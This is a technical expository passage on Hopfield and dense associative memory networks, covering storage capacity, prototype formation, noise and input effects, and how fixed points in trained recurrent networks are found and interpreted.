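In October 2026, Stojnic published a more precise result for patterns that come in groups. Each group has a hidden original, called an archetype, and M imperfect copies. Each unit of a copy matches the archetype with probability (1 + r)/2, where r measures the quality of the copies. At r = 0.8, 90% of units match on average. The result concerns how many archetypes the network can recover when it stores only the copies. The states it settles into near the archetypes are examples of prototype states.

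Stojnic derived this number as a function of M and r and compared it with simulations of 1,000 units storing 2,000 copies. Each simulation started the network at an overlap of 0.95 with an archetype and measured how close the network stayed. When r = 1, all the copies in a group are identical and the limit is the familiar 0.1379N, so the 2,000 copies can represent at most about 138 archetypes, with roughly 14.5 copies each. When r is lower, the differences between copies add to the crosstalk, so fewer archetypes fit and each needs more copies.

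The calculation agreed closely with the simulations over the whole range of r. An earlier method, which predicts recall from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the data, was accurate when the copies varied a lot but less accurate when they were nearly alike. Both methods assume that groups are the same size and that errors are independent from unit to unit. Photographs and sentences resemble one another in less orderly ways, so these formulas do not apply to them directly.

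### Sharper energy functions

The load limit of 0.138 is low for practical purposes because Hopfield's energy function squares each pattern's summed agreement with the state. In a network of 100 units, a perfectly matching pattern has a summed agreement of 100, and a random pattern has one of about 10 or −10. Squaring gives 10,000 and 100, so about 100 unrelated patterns together equal the right one. If the energy used fourth powers, it would take about 10,000.

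Krotov and Hopfield therefore generalised the energy to

E = −Σ_μ F(Σ_i ξ_i^μ s_i), with F(x) = xⁿ

For n = 2 this is the original network, apart from constants. To update a unit, one calculates the energy with the unit at +1 and at −1 and keeps the value that gives the lower energy. These networks are called dense associative memories.

The same signal-and-crosstalk calculation gives a crosstalk variance, relative to the square of the signal, of (2n − 3)!! × P/N^(n−1), where the double exclamation mark means the product of the odd numbers up to 2n − 3. This factor is 1 for n = 2, 3 for n = 3 and 15 for n = 4. If recall may get 0.5% of units wrong, a network of 1,000 units can hold about 150 patterns with n = 2, about 50,000 with n = 3 and about 10 million with n = 4. Capacity grows as N^(n−1), or as N^(n−1)/ln N if recall must be perfect.

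This estimate also covers only the first update, so its constants are as unreliable as those for n = 2. The power of N is better supported, because Demircigil and colleagues describe proofs of both growth rates for a closely related model, including a proof of their own.

The exponent n can determine whether a network stores anything. Krotov and Hopfield give the example of "exclusive or", in which the output is +1 when two inputs differ and −1 when they are equal. Its table has four patterns over three units: (−,−,−), (−,+,+), (+,−,+) and (+,+,−). With n = 2, the squared agreements add up to 12 for all eight possible states, so the energy is flat and the network stores nothing. With n = 3, each of the four patterns has an energy of −24 and each of the other states has +24. If the two inputs are held fixed, the third unit updates to the correct value. The network stores more patterns than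 it has units, and, unlike in an ordinary Hopfield network, the patterns' mirror images are not stable.

The exponent n also affects what each stored item represents. Krotov and Hopfield trained networks of this kind to classify handwritten digits, using 2,000 trainable memories. At n = 2 or 3, an individual memory did not look like a digit, and the network combined several partial matches to classify an image. At n = 20 or 30, one memory tended to dominate the sum and had to contain a whole digit. A higher exponent, which sharpens the energy, therefore makes it more likely that one stored pattern stands for one object, but classification was most accurate at intermediate exponents. At n = 3, the error rate was slightly below the 1.6% typical of n = 2.

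The extra capacity requires more connections. An energy with n = 3 involves products of three units, so the network needs a weight for every trio as well as, or instead of, every pair. With 1,000 units there are about 500,000 pairs and 166 million trios. Burns and Fukai argue that capacity is proportional to the number of connections. This makes sense if one counts stored values instead of patterns, because N^(n−1) patterns of N values each contain Nⁿ values, and the number of groups of n units also grows as Nⁿ. But the number of connections isn't the only factor, since recall also improved when they replaced some pairs with randomly chosen trios and kept the total the same as in an ordinary network.

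The capacity of dense memories also depends on whether the patterns have equal numbers of +1 and −1 values. *Bias-Induced Crossover in Absolute Capacity of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) examines patterns in which one value is more common. This bias doesn't change the growth rate of capacity for n = 3, but it does for n = 4 and 5 unless a correction counteracts it.

### Exponential capacity

Demircigil and colleagues replaced the power with an exponential, F(x) = eˣ, and proved that the number of stored patterns, P, can then grow exponentially with the number of units, N. Random patterns are all fixed points as long as P grows more slowly than 2^(N/2), the square root of the number of possible network states.

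The theorem also gives the price of error correction. If a fraction ρ of the units in a cue is wrong, the network still recovers every pattern in one update per unit, provided that P grows no faster than e^(aN), with

a < ¼[(1 + x) ln(1 + x) + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)] and x = 1 − 2ρ

These results are for very large networks, but putting N = 100 into the formula gives a rough idea of how the bound falls as cues contain more errors. With perfect cues, the bound is about 10¹⁵ patterns. With 10% of the units wrong, it is about 98 million, and with 25% wrong, about 700.

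Demircigil and colleagues describe basins almost as large as those of the original Hopfield network, while Ramsauer and colleagues say that the radius of attraction vanishes in the same model. Both are right, because the basins vanish only when the network stores the maximum of 2^(N/2) patterns. At that maximum, the stored patterns are stable, but the network cannot correct even a single error, so they are useless for recall from imperfect cues.

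### The continuous version

Ramsauer and colleagues extended the exponential model to states and patterns made of arbitrary real numbers. With the stored patterns as the columns of a matrix X, the update is

x → X softmax(βXᵀx)

The product Xᵀx contains one number for each pattern, which measures how well it matches the current state x. Softmax multiplies each match by β, the inverse temperature, raises e to the result, and divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The new state is the average of the patterns with these weights. Ramsauer and colleagues proved that repeating the update never raises the energy

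E = ½|x|² − (1/β) ln Σ_μ exp(β ξ^μ·x)

where ξ^μ·x is the match with pattern μ. (The same formula describes the attention mechanism in transformers, the networks behind current language models.)

Suppose that three patterns match the current state by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The table shows the weight that each receives.

| Match | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
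| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | less than 0.000001 |

At β = 1, the new state is a blend, and even the worst match contributes a fifth of it. At β = 20, the new state is almost entirely the best match. The result depends on β multiplied by the gap between the matches. Here the gap between the best and second-best matches is 0.2, so the best outweighs the second by a factor of e^(0.2β), which is 1.2 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 20. If the gap were 0.02, even β = 20 would give a blend of about 60% and 40%. A high β therefore produces a near-discrete choice only when one pattern matches clearly better than the rest.

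Testing for discrete attractors requires repeating the update, because softmax can give a sharp answer in a single step without any feedback. If the three patterns are orthogonal and have length 1, the weights from one step are the matches for the next. At β = 1, the second step gives weights of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29, and the state continues towards an equal blend of all three patterns. At β = 20, the second step gives pattern one a weight of more than 0.99999999, and the state stays there. As β increases, stable states dominated by one pattern appear at about β = 2.75, and the equal blend becomes unstable above β = 3. Between those values, the network has both kinds of stable state.

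### Averaged states

Patterns that are close together can share a single attractor. Take two patterns of length 1 whose match with each other is c, and suppose that all other patterns are far away. If d is the difference between their two weights, one update changes it to

d → tanh(½β(1 − c)d)

This has the same fixed points as the self-exciting unit, with w = ½β(1 − c). The network therefore settles halfway between the two patterns when w is at most 1, and each pattern has its own attractor when w is greater than 1.

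With β = 20, two patterns with a similarity of 0.8 have w = 2. The network then settles in one of two states, each a mix of 98% one pattern and 2% the other. Two patterns with a similarity of 0.95 have w = 0.5, and the network ends at their average even if it starts exactly at one of them. β would have to exceed 40 to separate them.

Ramsauer and colleagues describe three kinds of fixed point. If no pattern stands out, the network settles near the average of all of them. If some patterns are similar to one another but different from the others, it settles near the average of that group, which they call a metastable state. If a pattern is well separated from all the others, it has a fixed point close to it. Separation, Δ, is the pattern's match with itself minus its best match with any other pattern. The distance between a well-separated pattern and its fixed point shrinks at least as fast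 as e^(−βΔ).

A group average can still be discrete in the sense of the first four tests. It is an isolated stable state with a basin, but it represents the group, and the individual members can no longer be told apart. As β rises, groups split into smaller groups and finally into single patterns. The number of separate items in such a network therefore depends on β as well as on the stored patterns, so any report of that number should also give β.

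### Conditions on exponential capacity

Ramsauer and colleagues proved that the continuous network can also store exponentially many patterns. The proof assumes that the patterns are random points on a sphere whose radius grows with the square root of the number of dimensions.

When β is fixed, storing exponentially many patterns depends on the growing radius. If all patterns have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal, a cue identical to one of them gives that pattern a weight proportional to e^β and each of the others a weight proportional to about 1. With P patterns, the right one has most of the weight only if e^β is greater than P − 1. This allows about 485 million patterns at β = 20 but only three at β = 1. Exponential capacity therefore requires either longer patterns or a β that rises in proportion to the number of dimensions, which has the same effect.

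The guaranteed number of patterns can be small even though it grows exponentially with dimension. In the two examples Ramsauer and colleagues give for their theorem, the formula guarantees about 11 patterns in 75 dimensions and about 7 in 20 dimensions, each with a probability of 99.9%. These are lower bounds, so the true capacity may be far higher, but the theorem does not show that at these sizes.

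Lucibello and Mézard (2023), in *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories*, calculated exact thresholds for recalling a typical random pattern in very large networks. They write the number of patterns as e^(aN). If all the patterns have the same length, a can increase without limit as β rises, but the basins become very small. For a fixed number of patterns, raising β first makes recall possible and then widens the basins until they reach a maximum size set by the nearest other pattern, after which raising β further has no effect. If the network stores far fewer patterns than it could, the basins are very large.

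The results are worse when the patterns vary in length. If their values are drawn from a bell curve, a typical pattern is recoverable only up to a = 0.5, however high β is. Recovering every pattern is harder, because a short pattern may match a longer neighbour better than it matches itself. Lucibello and Mézard could guarantee recovery of every pattern only up to about a = 0.17, and their simulations suggest that the true limit is not much higher. When this model fails to recall a random pattern, its state moves towards the average of all the patterns, which is close to zero.

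Real data are neither random nor evenly spread, so in practice whether each pattern gets its own attractor depends mainly on how well separated the patterns are. A network might store a million photographs of distinct objects as separate attractors but merge a hundred nearly identical ones into a single averaged state.

The capacity of the softmax update is exponential in the number of units that hold the current state, but not in the amount of memory the system needs. Hopfield's network of 100 units has 4,950 distinct weights, no matter how many patterns it stores. The softmax update uses the matrix X, which contains every pattern in full, so storing the 98 million patterns of the earlier example would take almost 10 billion numbers. *Mnemosyne* (2023) makes the same point about memory in the exponential model and adds that the computing time is also proportional to the number of stored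 patterns.

The same model can be built from ordinary pairwise connections by adding hidden units, but in earlier designs the number of stored patterns grows at most linearly with the number of hidden units. *A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* (2026) changes the hidden units' activation function so that the number of stored patterns grows exponentially instead. These patterns cannot all be chosen independently, because the network has too few weights to specify them. Dehghani points out that a network can have exponentially many stable states without being able to store an equally large set of arbitrary data.

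## Why the network settles on one pattern and not another

Hopfield stored five random patterns once each, yet his network reached some of them far more often than others. Accidental overlaps between random patterns can make some basins larger, but items in the world differ more systematically, since some occur more often than others and some resemble one another. Outside input and noise may also keep acting on the network while it settles.

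### Closeness and strength

If a network holds a few nearly orthogonal patterns of equal strength, it usually settles on the one closest to the cue, because each pattern contributes to a unit's input in proportion to its overlap with the current state. With more patterns, closeness to the cue predicts the outcome less reliably. Horner and Kühn report that the unintended attractors that appear at higher loads mainly narrow the basins of the stored patterns, and Chen and colleagues point out that narrower basins tolerate less noise.

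A network can also store the same pattern more than once. The Hebbian rule adds the pattern's contribution to the weights each time, so a pattern stored d times has strength d, and the input to a unit becomes

h_i ≈ Σ_μ d_μ m^μ ξ_i^μ

Which pattern the network settles on depends on each pattern's strength multiplied by its overlap with the cue. Suppose two orthogonal patterns are stored over 100 units, pattern one with strength 2 and pattern two with strength 1. The cue matches both patterns at the 50 units where they agree. At the 50 where they differ, it matches pattern one at 20 and pattern two at 30, so its overlap is 0.4 with pattern one and 0.6 with pattern two. The products are 0.8 and 0.6, so the network settles on pattern one even though the cue is closer to pattern two.

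The input to each unit is 0.8ξ¹ + 0.6ξ². Where the patterns agree, the input has size 1.4 and the sign they share. Where they differ, it has size 0.2 and the sign of pattern one. Every flip therefore moves the state towards pattern one and increases that pattern's advantage, so the network recalls pattern one whatever order the units update in, even though the cue was closer to pattern two. If the patterns had equal strengths, the same cue would have led to pattern two.

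Pattern two is still an attractor. If the network starts exactly there, its overlaps with patterns one and two are 0 and 1, the input is ξ², and no unit changes. But a cue now leads to pattern two only if its overlap with pattern two is more than twice its overlap with pattern one.

### Well depth and basin size

With unequal strengths, the energy is −(N/2) Σ_μ d_μ (m^μ)², apart from a constant. It is −N at pattern one and −N/2 at pattern two, so the stronger pattern has both the deeper well and the larger basin. Well depth and basin size are different properties, as increasing the strength of pattern one while keeping pattern two at strength 1 shows.

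The table shows a path from pattern two to pattern one in which the units that differ between them flip one at a time. The last column gives the climb, which is how much higher the energy is at the path's highest point than at pattern two.

| Strength of pattern one | Energy at pattern one | Energy at pattern two | Part of the path that leads back to pattern two | Climb out of pattern two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
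| 1 | −0.5N | −0.5N | 1/2 | 0.25N |
| 2 | −N | −0.5N | 1/3 | 0.17N |
| 4 | −2N | −0.5N | 1/5 | 0.10N |
| 9 | −4.5N | −0.5N | 1/10 | 0.05N |

The energy at pattern two stays the same, but its basin shrinks to a fifth of its original extent along this path as the energy barrier on the side of pattern one falls. Measuring only the energy of each stable state would not reveal this change. Without noise, the outcome depends on which basin the cue is in, regardless of the basin's depth.

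### Patterns stored many times

A strong pattern can remain stable at a load far too high for ordinary ones. A pattern of strength d produces a signal of d, while crosstalk from the other patterns still has a typical size of √α, where α is the load. The error rate on the first update depends only on d/√α, so doubling the strength should allow four times the load at the same error rate.

Edalat (2013), in *Capacity of strong attractor patterns to model behavioural and cognitive prototypes*, extended the full theory to a network with one strong pattern and found that the strong pattern's limit is higher than d² × 0.138, where d is the number of times it is stored. A pattern stored three times in 1,000 units can therefore be retrieved among more than 1,200 others. His equations give an overlap of about 0.99 at that load, so recall is nearly perfect. Patterns stored once can't be retrieved, because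 the load is about nine times their limit.

Edalat proposes such patterns as a model of attachment types and of habits that people learn through long repetition. The mathematics shows that a repeated pattern would persist in a crowded memory of this kind, but he offers no behavioural data on whether human attachment works this way.

### Prototypes

The chairs a person sees are similar but rarely identical. In a Hopfield network, similar patterns like these can together strengthen a state that matches none of them. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (McAlister, Robins and Szymanski, 2024) calculates how much they strengthen it.

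Suppose each example is a copy of a common core in which every unit has the wrong value with probability p. An example adds +1/N to the weight between two units if they have equal values and −1/N if they have opposite values. This is the same contribution that the core would have made if both units are correct or both are wrong, and the opposite contribution if exactly one is wrong. The average contribution is therefore (1 − 2p)² times that of the core itself, and n examples support the core as strongly as

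n(1 − 2p)²

direct presentations of it. Ten examples at p = 0.2 give 3.6, compared with 1 for a single stored pattern. Stojnic's calculation for groups of copies contains the same factor, with his r equal to 1 − 2p.

| Chance that a unit differs from the core | Support per example | Examples needed to equal one stored pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 7 |
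| 0.4 | 0.04 | 25 |

The examples also destabilize one another. At p = 0.2, two examples typically have an overlap of 0.36. Suppose the network is at one example, and consider a unit where that example differs from the core. The example's own contribution of 1 holds the unit in place, but every other example pushes the unit towards the core by 0.216 on average, so five others are enough to outweigh it. From about six examples on, the individual examples tend to lose their attractors, and the network moves from each of them towards the core.

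Strictly, the favoured state is the majority vote of the examples, since the network never receives the core. With ten examples at p = 0.2, the vote differs from the core at about 2% of units, and this difference disappears as more examples are added.

McAlister and colleagues tested this in simulations. In each experiment, they started the network from 100,000 probes, which were noisy versions of a core, and recorded where it settled. In one set of runs, a network of 250 units stored examples of a single core together with up to 1,000 unrelated random patterns. With 1,000 unrelated patterns and few examples, the most common final state was far from the core even at p = 0.15. With enough examples, the most common final state was at or very near the core in every condition, and the share of probes that ended there approached 100%.

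The load in that hardest case is about 4, nearly 30 times the usual limit. Under Edalat's square law, a pattern needs a strength of about 5.4 to remain stable at that load. At p = 0.15, this takes about 11 examples, and real categories often have many more members than that.

Other runs stored several groups of examples at once. With 0.05 cores per unit, the most common final states lay almost exactly at the cores and attracted nearly all the probes. Near 0.138 cores per unit, adding examples enlarged the basins, but some probes always ended elsewhere, and poorer examples (p = 0.3 or more) noticeably displaced the final states. With 0.5 cores per unit, no prototypes formed, and adding examples did not help. The network can therefore store about as many prototypes as ordinary patterns, although each prototype may replace hundreds of examples.

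The probes all started near a core, so these figures measure the basin close to each prototype, not its share of the whole state space. The simulations also gave every core the same number of examples, so they don't show how a common category competes with a rare one.

McAlister and colleagues found further evidence that a state's total energy is a poor summary of it when they compared how firmly each unit was held in place by its input. Near the capacity limit, all the units in a prototype state had inputs of similar strength. In unintended states, some units were held very firmly and the rest were barely stable, so a small change to the weights could destroy the state.

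The basic effect had been known for decades. Fontanari studied it in *Generalization in a Hopfield network* (1990). In *Categorization and generalization in the Hopfield model* (1992), Branchtein and Arenzon trained simulated networks on noisy examples and found an abrupt transition between recalling the examples and recalling the concept behind them. Because the transition is abrupt, a few extra examples can change what the network's discrete states represent, from individual items to a category, without any change to its units or update rule.

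### Input that stays on

So far the cue has only set the starting state. In a brain, or any other system with continuous input, nothing resets the units before each recall, and the input usually continues while the network settles.

An outside input can determine which pattern the network settles on, and models usually add this input directly to each unit. Montanari and colleagues describe the weights as shaping the energy landscape and the inputs as tilting it. Suppose a network of on-off units is at pattern two (ξ²), both patterns have strength 1, and a constant input hξ¹ pushes it toward pattern one (ξ¹). The total input is ξ² + hξ¹, so nothing changes while h is below 1. When h is above 1, every unit where the patterns differ becomes unstable, and the network moves to pattern one. Added input can also select a pattern over its mirror image, which the weights alone cannot do.

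An input that blends several patterns pushes the units towards a state that matches none of them. Betteti, Bullo and colleagues simulated this in *Input-Driven Dynamics for Robust Memory Retrieval in Hopfield Networks* (2024) and found that the network settled in a mixture for as long as the input lasted. Switching the input off after a short time let the network recall the strongest pattern in the blend, but each new input immediately wiped out the previous activity.

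Their alternative is to let the input change the strengths of the stored patterns. If w_μ is the match between the input and pattern μ, the connection between units i and j becomes

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ w_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

and the units follow dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(x_j). To find out whether pattern μ can be a fixed point, set every x_i to γξ_i^μ. If the patterns are orthogonal, all the others drop out and the condition is γ = w_μ tanh(γ). This is the balance condition for the self-exciting unit, written in terms of the unit's potential, so a nonzero solution exists only if w_μ is greater than 1.

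A pattern's fixed point can exist without being stable. It may be stable against disturbances along its own pattern but unstable in the direction of a stronger one. Betteti and colleagues proved that a pattern is stable only if its weight exceeds a second, higher threshold, which depends on the largest weight present. With tanh units, this threshold is about 1.25 when the largest weight is 2, about 1.52 when it is 4 and about 1.92 when it is 10. A pattern with a weight of 1.5 is therefore stable beside one with a weight of 2 but not beside one with a weight of 4. Its energy is the same in both cases, but beside the pattern with a weight of 4 it is a saddle instead of a minimum, so a small disturbance can move the state away from it.

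If every weight is below 1, no memory exists and the activity decays to zero, which Betteti and colleagues call the confusion state. Like the all-off state that Hopfield obtained by adding thresholds, it allows the network to settle without recalling a memory. But an unfamiliar input and a familiar one that is too faint can both lead to this state, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

In the simulations, the strongest component of the input had a weight between 2 and 3.5, and the others had weights between 0.8 and 1.5. The network recalled the strongest component. When the input changed, the network held the old memory for a while before switching.

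The model explains only part of how the network selects a pattern. Something must first compute how well the input matches each stored pattern and adjust the connections accordingly, so part of the selection happens before the network settles. Betteti and colleagues suggest that fast changes in synapses do this, but they leave experimental tests to future work. The input also strengthens a pattern and its mirror image equally, so which of the two the network settles on still depends on the starting state.

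### Noise

Noise can push the network out of a shallow well, so over time the network is more likely to be in a deeper one. According to Montanari and colleagues, the long-run probability of finding the network in a state of energy E is proportional to e^(−E/T), where T is the noise level.

In the 100-unit example with strengths 2 and 1, the climb out of pattern two is about 17 and the climb out of pattern one is about 67. At low noise, the typical time to escape a pattern grows roughly as e^(climb/T), so the network escapes from pattern two far more often than from pattern one. The outcome depends mainly on the basins soon after the cue, but after a long enough time it depends on the energies, and the network is almost always near pattern one whatever the cue was.

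The time noise takes to push the network out of a stored pattern depends on the network's size, because the energy barriers around the pattern grow in proportion to N, the number of neurons. In a large network, a pattern can withstand moderate noise for longer than any experiment lasts, unless something has lowered those barriers.

A changing input can move the network from one stored pattern to another. Betteti and colleagues ran their model with an input that switched from one dominant pattern to another while the old pattern remained stable. The network left the old pattern only when there was noise, which let it escape the flattened energy well and settle in the new, deeper one, usually after a brief delay. The delay helps because a momentary error in the input ends before the network responds to it.

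Stronger noise destroys weak memories altogether. Edalat showed that at light loads the highest noise level a pattern can withstand equals its strength, so the limit of 1 applies only to patterns stored once. At T = 1.5, a pattern has to be stored twice to remain stable.

### Unlearning and related rules

In 1983 Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer proposed a way to make memories more equally accessible. They started the network from a random state, let it settle, and then applied the Hebbian rule with its sign reversed, which slightly weakened the state the network had reached. A random start is more likely to fall in a large basin, so repeating the procedure weakens the states with the largest basins most. In simulations it improved access to the stored memories and reduced the number of unintended ones. Francis Crick and Graeme Mitchison suggested in the same year that dreaming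 has a similar function.

Unlearning does little to reduce the advantage of a pattern that is simply stored more strongly. With orthogonal patterns of strengths 2 and 1, about 70% of random starts in a large network lead to the stronger pattern or its mirror image. If small unlearning steps continue until half of the total strength is gone, the strengths are about 0.96 and 0.54, and that share falls only to about 68%. Further unlearning eventually erases both patterns.

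Other rules prevent the imbalance from arising. McAlister and colleagues review several of them:

- Haim Sompolinsky studied weights that saturate. Features that often occur together soon drive their weights to the ceiling, after which further repetitions have little effect and newer patterns can catch up.
- Sigurd Diederich and Manfred Opper's rule checks each pattern and adds its contribution only if the pattern is not yet stable. In the two-pattern example, the second presentation of pattern one would add nothing, so both patterns would end with a strength of 1.

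Rules of the second kind can store up to 2N random patterns in a network of N units. If there are too many patterns to store, training never finishes, so McAlister and colleagues did not use one of these rules to study prototypes. In *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks*, Blümel, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained each unit so that the input from the other units carried the same information as the correct value. Their 100-unit networks stored 1.59 patterns per unit, more than ten times the Hebbian limit.

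### When favouring common patterns is useful

Merging examples into a prototype is useful if the differences between them are noise. The prototype is then more accurate than any single example, storing it frees capacity, and the network will probably settle on it when given a new example. Human categories are somewhat similar. McAlister and colleagues cite Eleanor Rosch's 1973 experiments, in which people could identify the most representative member of a category. But if the differences carry information, as they do between the faces of two sisters, merging the examples erases the details the memory was meant to keep.

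Favouring the more frequent of two distinct patterns can also be reasonable, just as a doctor should think of the common disease first when symptoms are ambiguous. But the Hebbian network gives frequency far too much weight. The 100-unit cue in the earlier example differed from pattern one at 30 units and from pattern two at 20. If noise had flipped each unit of the original with a probability of 25%, the cue would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, times as likely to have come from pattern two if both patterns were equally common. If pattern one is twice as common, the odds are still about 30,000 to 1 in favour of pattern two, yet the network recalls pattern one.

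The network multiplies each pattern's strength by its overlap with the current state. If one pattern's strength doubles, a competitor needs twice as much overlap as before to win, however many units there are. A correct calculation of the most likely pattern would count each pattern's frequency only once, while the evidence would grow with every unit observed.

The network recalls rare items worst when they resemble a common category. Suppose it stores ten examples of a common disease at p = 0.2 and one case of a rare disease whose pattern matches the common core at 70% of units, an overlap of 0.4. Even if the network starts from a perfect description of the rare case, the ten examples push the units where the two patterns differ towards the common disease with an average strength of 3.6 × 0.4 = 1.44. The stored rare case holds those units in place with a strength of 1, so most of them flip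 and the network ends at or near the common disease. Storing the rare case a second time would raise its strength to 2, which on average is enough to hold those units, so a system that rehearses its exceptions can keep them. Another solution is to use two memories, one that gives each episode a nearly orthogonal pattern and one in which similar episodes overlap and form prototypes.

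## Stable states that trained recurrent networks develop

A Hopfield network's weights are calculated from a list of patterns, so its designer knows which states should be stable. Most recurrent networks instead start with random weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error in the network's outputs. Training doesn't directly specify the network's internal states. If attractors form, researchers have to find them in a space that may have a thousand dimensions, then work out what they do.

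### How to search for fixed points

Letting a network run until it stops reveals some of its attractors but not its unstable fixed points, which matter because the boundaries between basins run through them. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, described a search that finds both. If the network follows dx/dt = F(x), then F(x) is the velocity of the state at x, and the quantity

q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

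is zero at fixed points and positive everywhere else. The search has four steps.

1. Run the trained network on its task and save a random sample of the states it passes through.
2. From each saved state, look for a nearby state with a smaller q, much as training looks for weights with a smaller error. The weights stay fixed. The search does not follow the path the network would take, so it can end at an unstable point as easily as at a stable one.
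3. If q falls practically to zero, the state is a fixed point. If the search stops at a small but nonzero value, the state is a slow point, where the activity drifts but barely changes during the task.
4. Work out whether small deviations from the point grow or shrink.

The fourth step uses the fact that the equations are almost linear very close to a fixed point. The Jacobian is a table showing how a small change in each unit alters the velocity of every unit. Its eigenvectors are patterns of deviation that keep their shape as they grow or shrink, and each has an eigenvalue λ that sets the rate, because the deviation changes as e^(λt). If every λ is negative, the point is stable. If some are positive, the point is a saddle, which attracts the state along most directions and repels it along the rest. (When λ is a complex number, its real part matters and the deviation also rotates. In a network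 that updates in steps, each step multiplies the deviation by λ, so stability requires a size below 1.)

Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a two-variable system:

dx₁/dt = (1 − x₁²)x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁/2 − x₂

The system has fixed points at (1, ½), (−1, −½) and (0, 0). The first two are stable because both eigenvalues are −1 at each point. The third is a saddle because its eigenvalues are about 0.37 and −1.37. A simulation would normally end at one of the stable points and never show the saddle.

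Slow points should be examined as carefully as true fixed points. Another of their examples is the system dx₁/dt = x₂ − (x₁² + ¼ + a), dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂. With a = −0.01 there are two fixed points, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₁ = 0.6. With a = +0.01 there are none, but the state moves past (0.5, 0.505) at a speed of only 0.007. Over a short task, an observer could easily mistake that region for a stable state.

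The search gives no guarantee that it has found every fixed point. It also begins from states the network visits during its task, so it reveals little about the rest of the state space.

### A memory for three bits

Sussillo and Barak applied the method to a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input is usually zero but occasionally sends a brief pulse of +1 or −1. Each output must show the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two inputs, so the network must hold one of eight combinations of signs until the next pulse arrives.

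The search started from 600 states and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable memory states, one for each combination of bits, and they lay roughly at the corners of a cube. Two others had four unstable directions each and no obvious function. The remaining 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction, and the paths leading away from each one ended at two different memory states. A cube has only 12 edges, so some neighbouring corners had more than one saddle between them.

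To test whether the network used the saddles, they examined the change from (−1, −1, −1) to (+1, −1, −1), raising the pulse size from 0 to 1 in small steps. Weak pulses moved the state towards the saddle, after which it returned to its old corner. Stronger pulses moved it closer to the saddle, until it crossed over and settled in the new corner. A gradual increase in pulse size therefore produced an abrupt switch in the final state.

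This network does well on the first four tests for discreteness. Its memory states are separate, and it returns to them after small disturbances, switches between them at a boundary and stays in them after the input ends. Much of this follows from the training targets, which require outputs of +1 or −1 that persist until the next pulse, but the training did not specify the cube or its saddles.

The fifth test is how later processing uses the states. Each output responds to one direction in the state space and gives the value of one bit, regardless of the other two. The eight attractors are therefore the possible combinations of three bits, not eight unrelated items. A similar network for 20 bits would need about a million stable states, one for each combination of values, but its outputs would still distinguish only 20 items with two values each.

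### Two answers without two attractors

A task with discrete answers does not always produce discrete attractors. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained networks to read a review one word at a time and judge it positive or negative. In the network they analysed most closely, which was trained on Yelp reviews, they found about 500 approximate fixed points spread along a curve. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it, so the state's position along the curve acted as a running score of the review's sentiment.

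The eigenvalues show how long the score lasts. At points along the curve, the largest eigenvalue was close to 1, and a deviation in its direction took about 1,000 words to decay to 37% of its size. Deviations in the next two directions took about 100 words to decay by the same amount. An average Yelp review has about 175 words, so roughly 84% of the first word's effect along the slowest direction remains at the end, compared with 17% along the other two.

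A final output unit gives "positive" or "negative" depending on which side of the midpoint the state has reached. The recurrent state itself remains graded, so replacing one mild word with another moves the final state slightly. If the network had two basins instead, the same replacement would leave the final state where it was.

The same mechanism appeared in nearly all combinations of four network designs and three sets of reviews. One exception, a simple network trained on Yelp reviews, had an unstable oscillation. Counting words is enough to achieve most of the accuracy. A classifier that ignored word order scored 93.4% on Yelp, compared with 95.8% for the best recurrent network. On IMDB film reviews, it beat all four recurrent designs.

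Counting positive and negative words cannot explain how a network handles "not bad". *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied a toy version of the task in which "not" reversed the meaning of the next four words and "extremely" strengthened only the next one. The trained network still had a line attractor for the sentiment score. Directions with short decay times carried the effects of "not" and "extremely", so the network represented each temporary context with a state that faded as the modifier stopped applying.

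With more categories, the line becomes a continuous shape with more dimensions. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes earlier findings that networks sorting text into N categories develop an attractor with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three categories. The network's position within the triangle records the evidence so far for each category. This suits the task better than three separate stable points would, because a network that settled at one of them early would lose the difference between weak and strong evidence.

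### Why an imperfect line or ring still works

The curve in the sentiment networks consists of slow points, like the "ghost" that remains when a small change to the weights breaks up an exact continuous attractor. Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem about dynamical systems to show that such a ghost always remains if the change is small enough and the activity returns to the original line or ring much faster than it moves along it. After such a change to a ring, either stable points and saddles alternate around it, or the activity circulates forever.

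They also show that after time t, the average error in the stored value is at most t multiplied by the greatest speed along the ring. If the state never drifts faster than 0.01 degrees per step, for example, the average error after 256 steps is below 2.6 degrees. An older result from Sussillo and Barak is consistent with this. They trained a network of 100 units to report the average of the last two pulses, which requires a plane of stable states, and found a plane of slow points with only two true fixed points. Random changes to the weights made the output drift, but its mean squared error stayed below 0.01.

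Ságodi and colleagues trained networks of several designs and sizes either to track the direction of a turning head or to remember a target's position on a circle. They added noise to the networks' states during training, which rewards states that correct disturbances. All the solutions they examined had a slow ring or a closely related shape, and most had a limited number of stable points around the ring.

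Networks with different numbers of stable points could perform equally well over the 256 steps they had trained on but differ in accuracy afterward. The stored angle eventually drifts to the nearest stable point in the direction it is moving. If the points were evenly spaced with boundaries halfway between them, the final error could reach 22.5 degrees with eight points but only 6 degrees with 30.

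These stable points are discrete attractors by the usual definition, but they do not represent eight or 30 particular directions. Training selected for slow drift, and the points are where the remaining drift stops. The output unit always decodes the angle as a continuous quantity, so it would be a mistake to assign a separate meaning to each fixed point.

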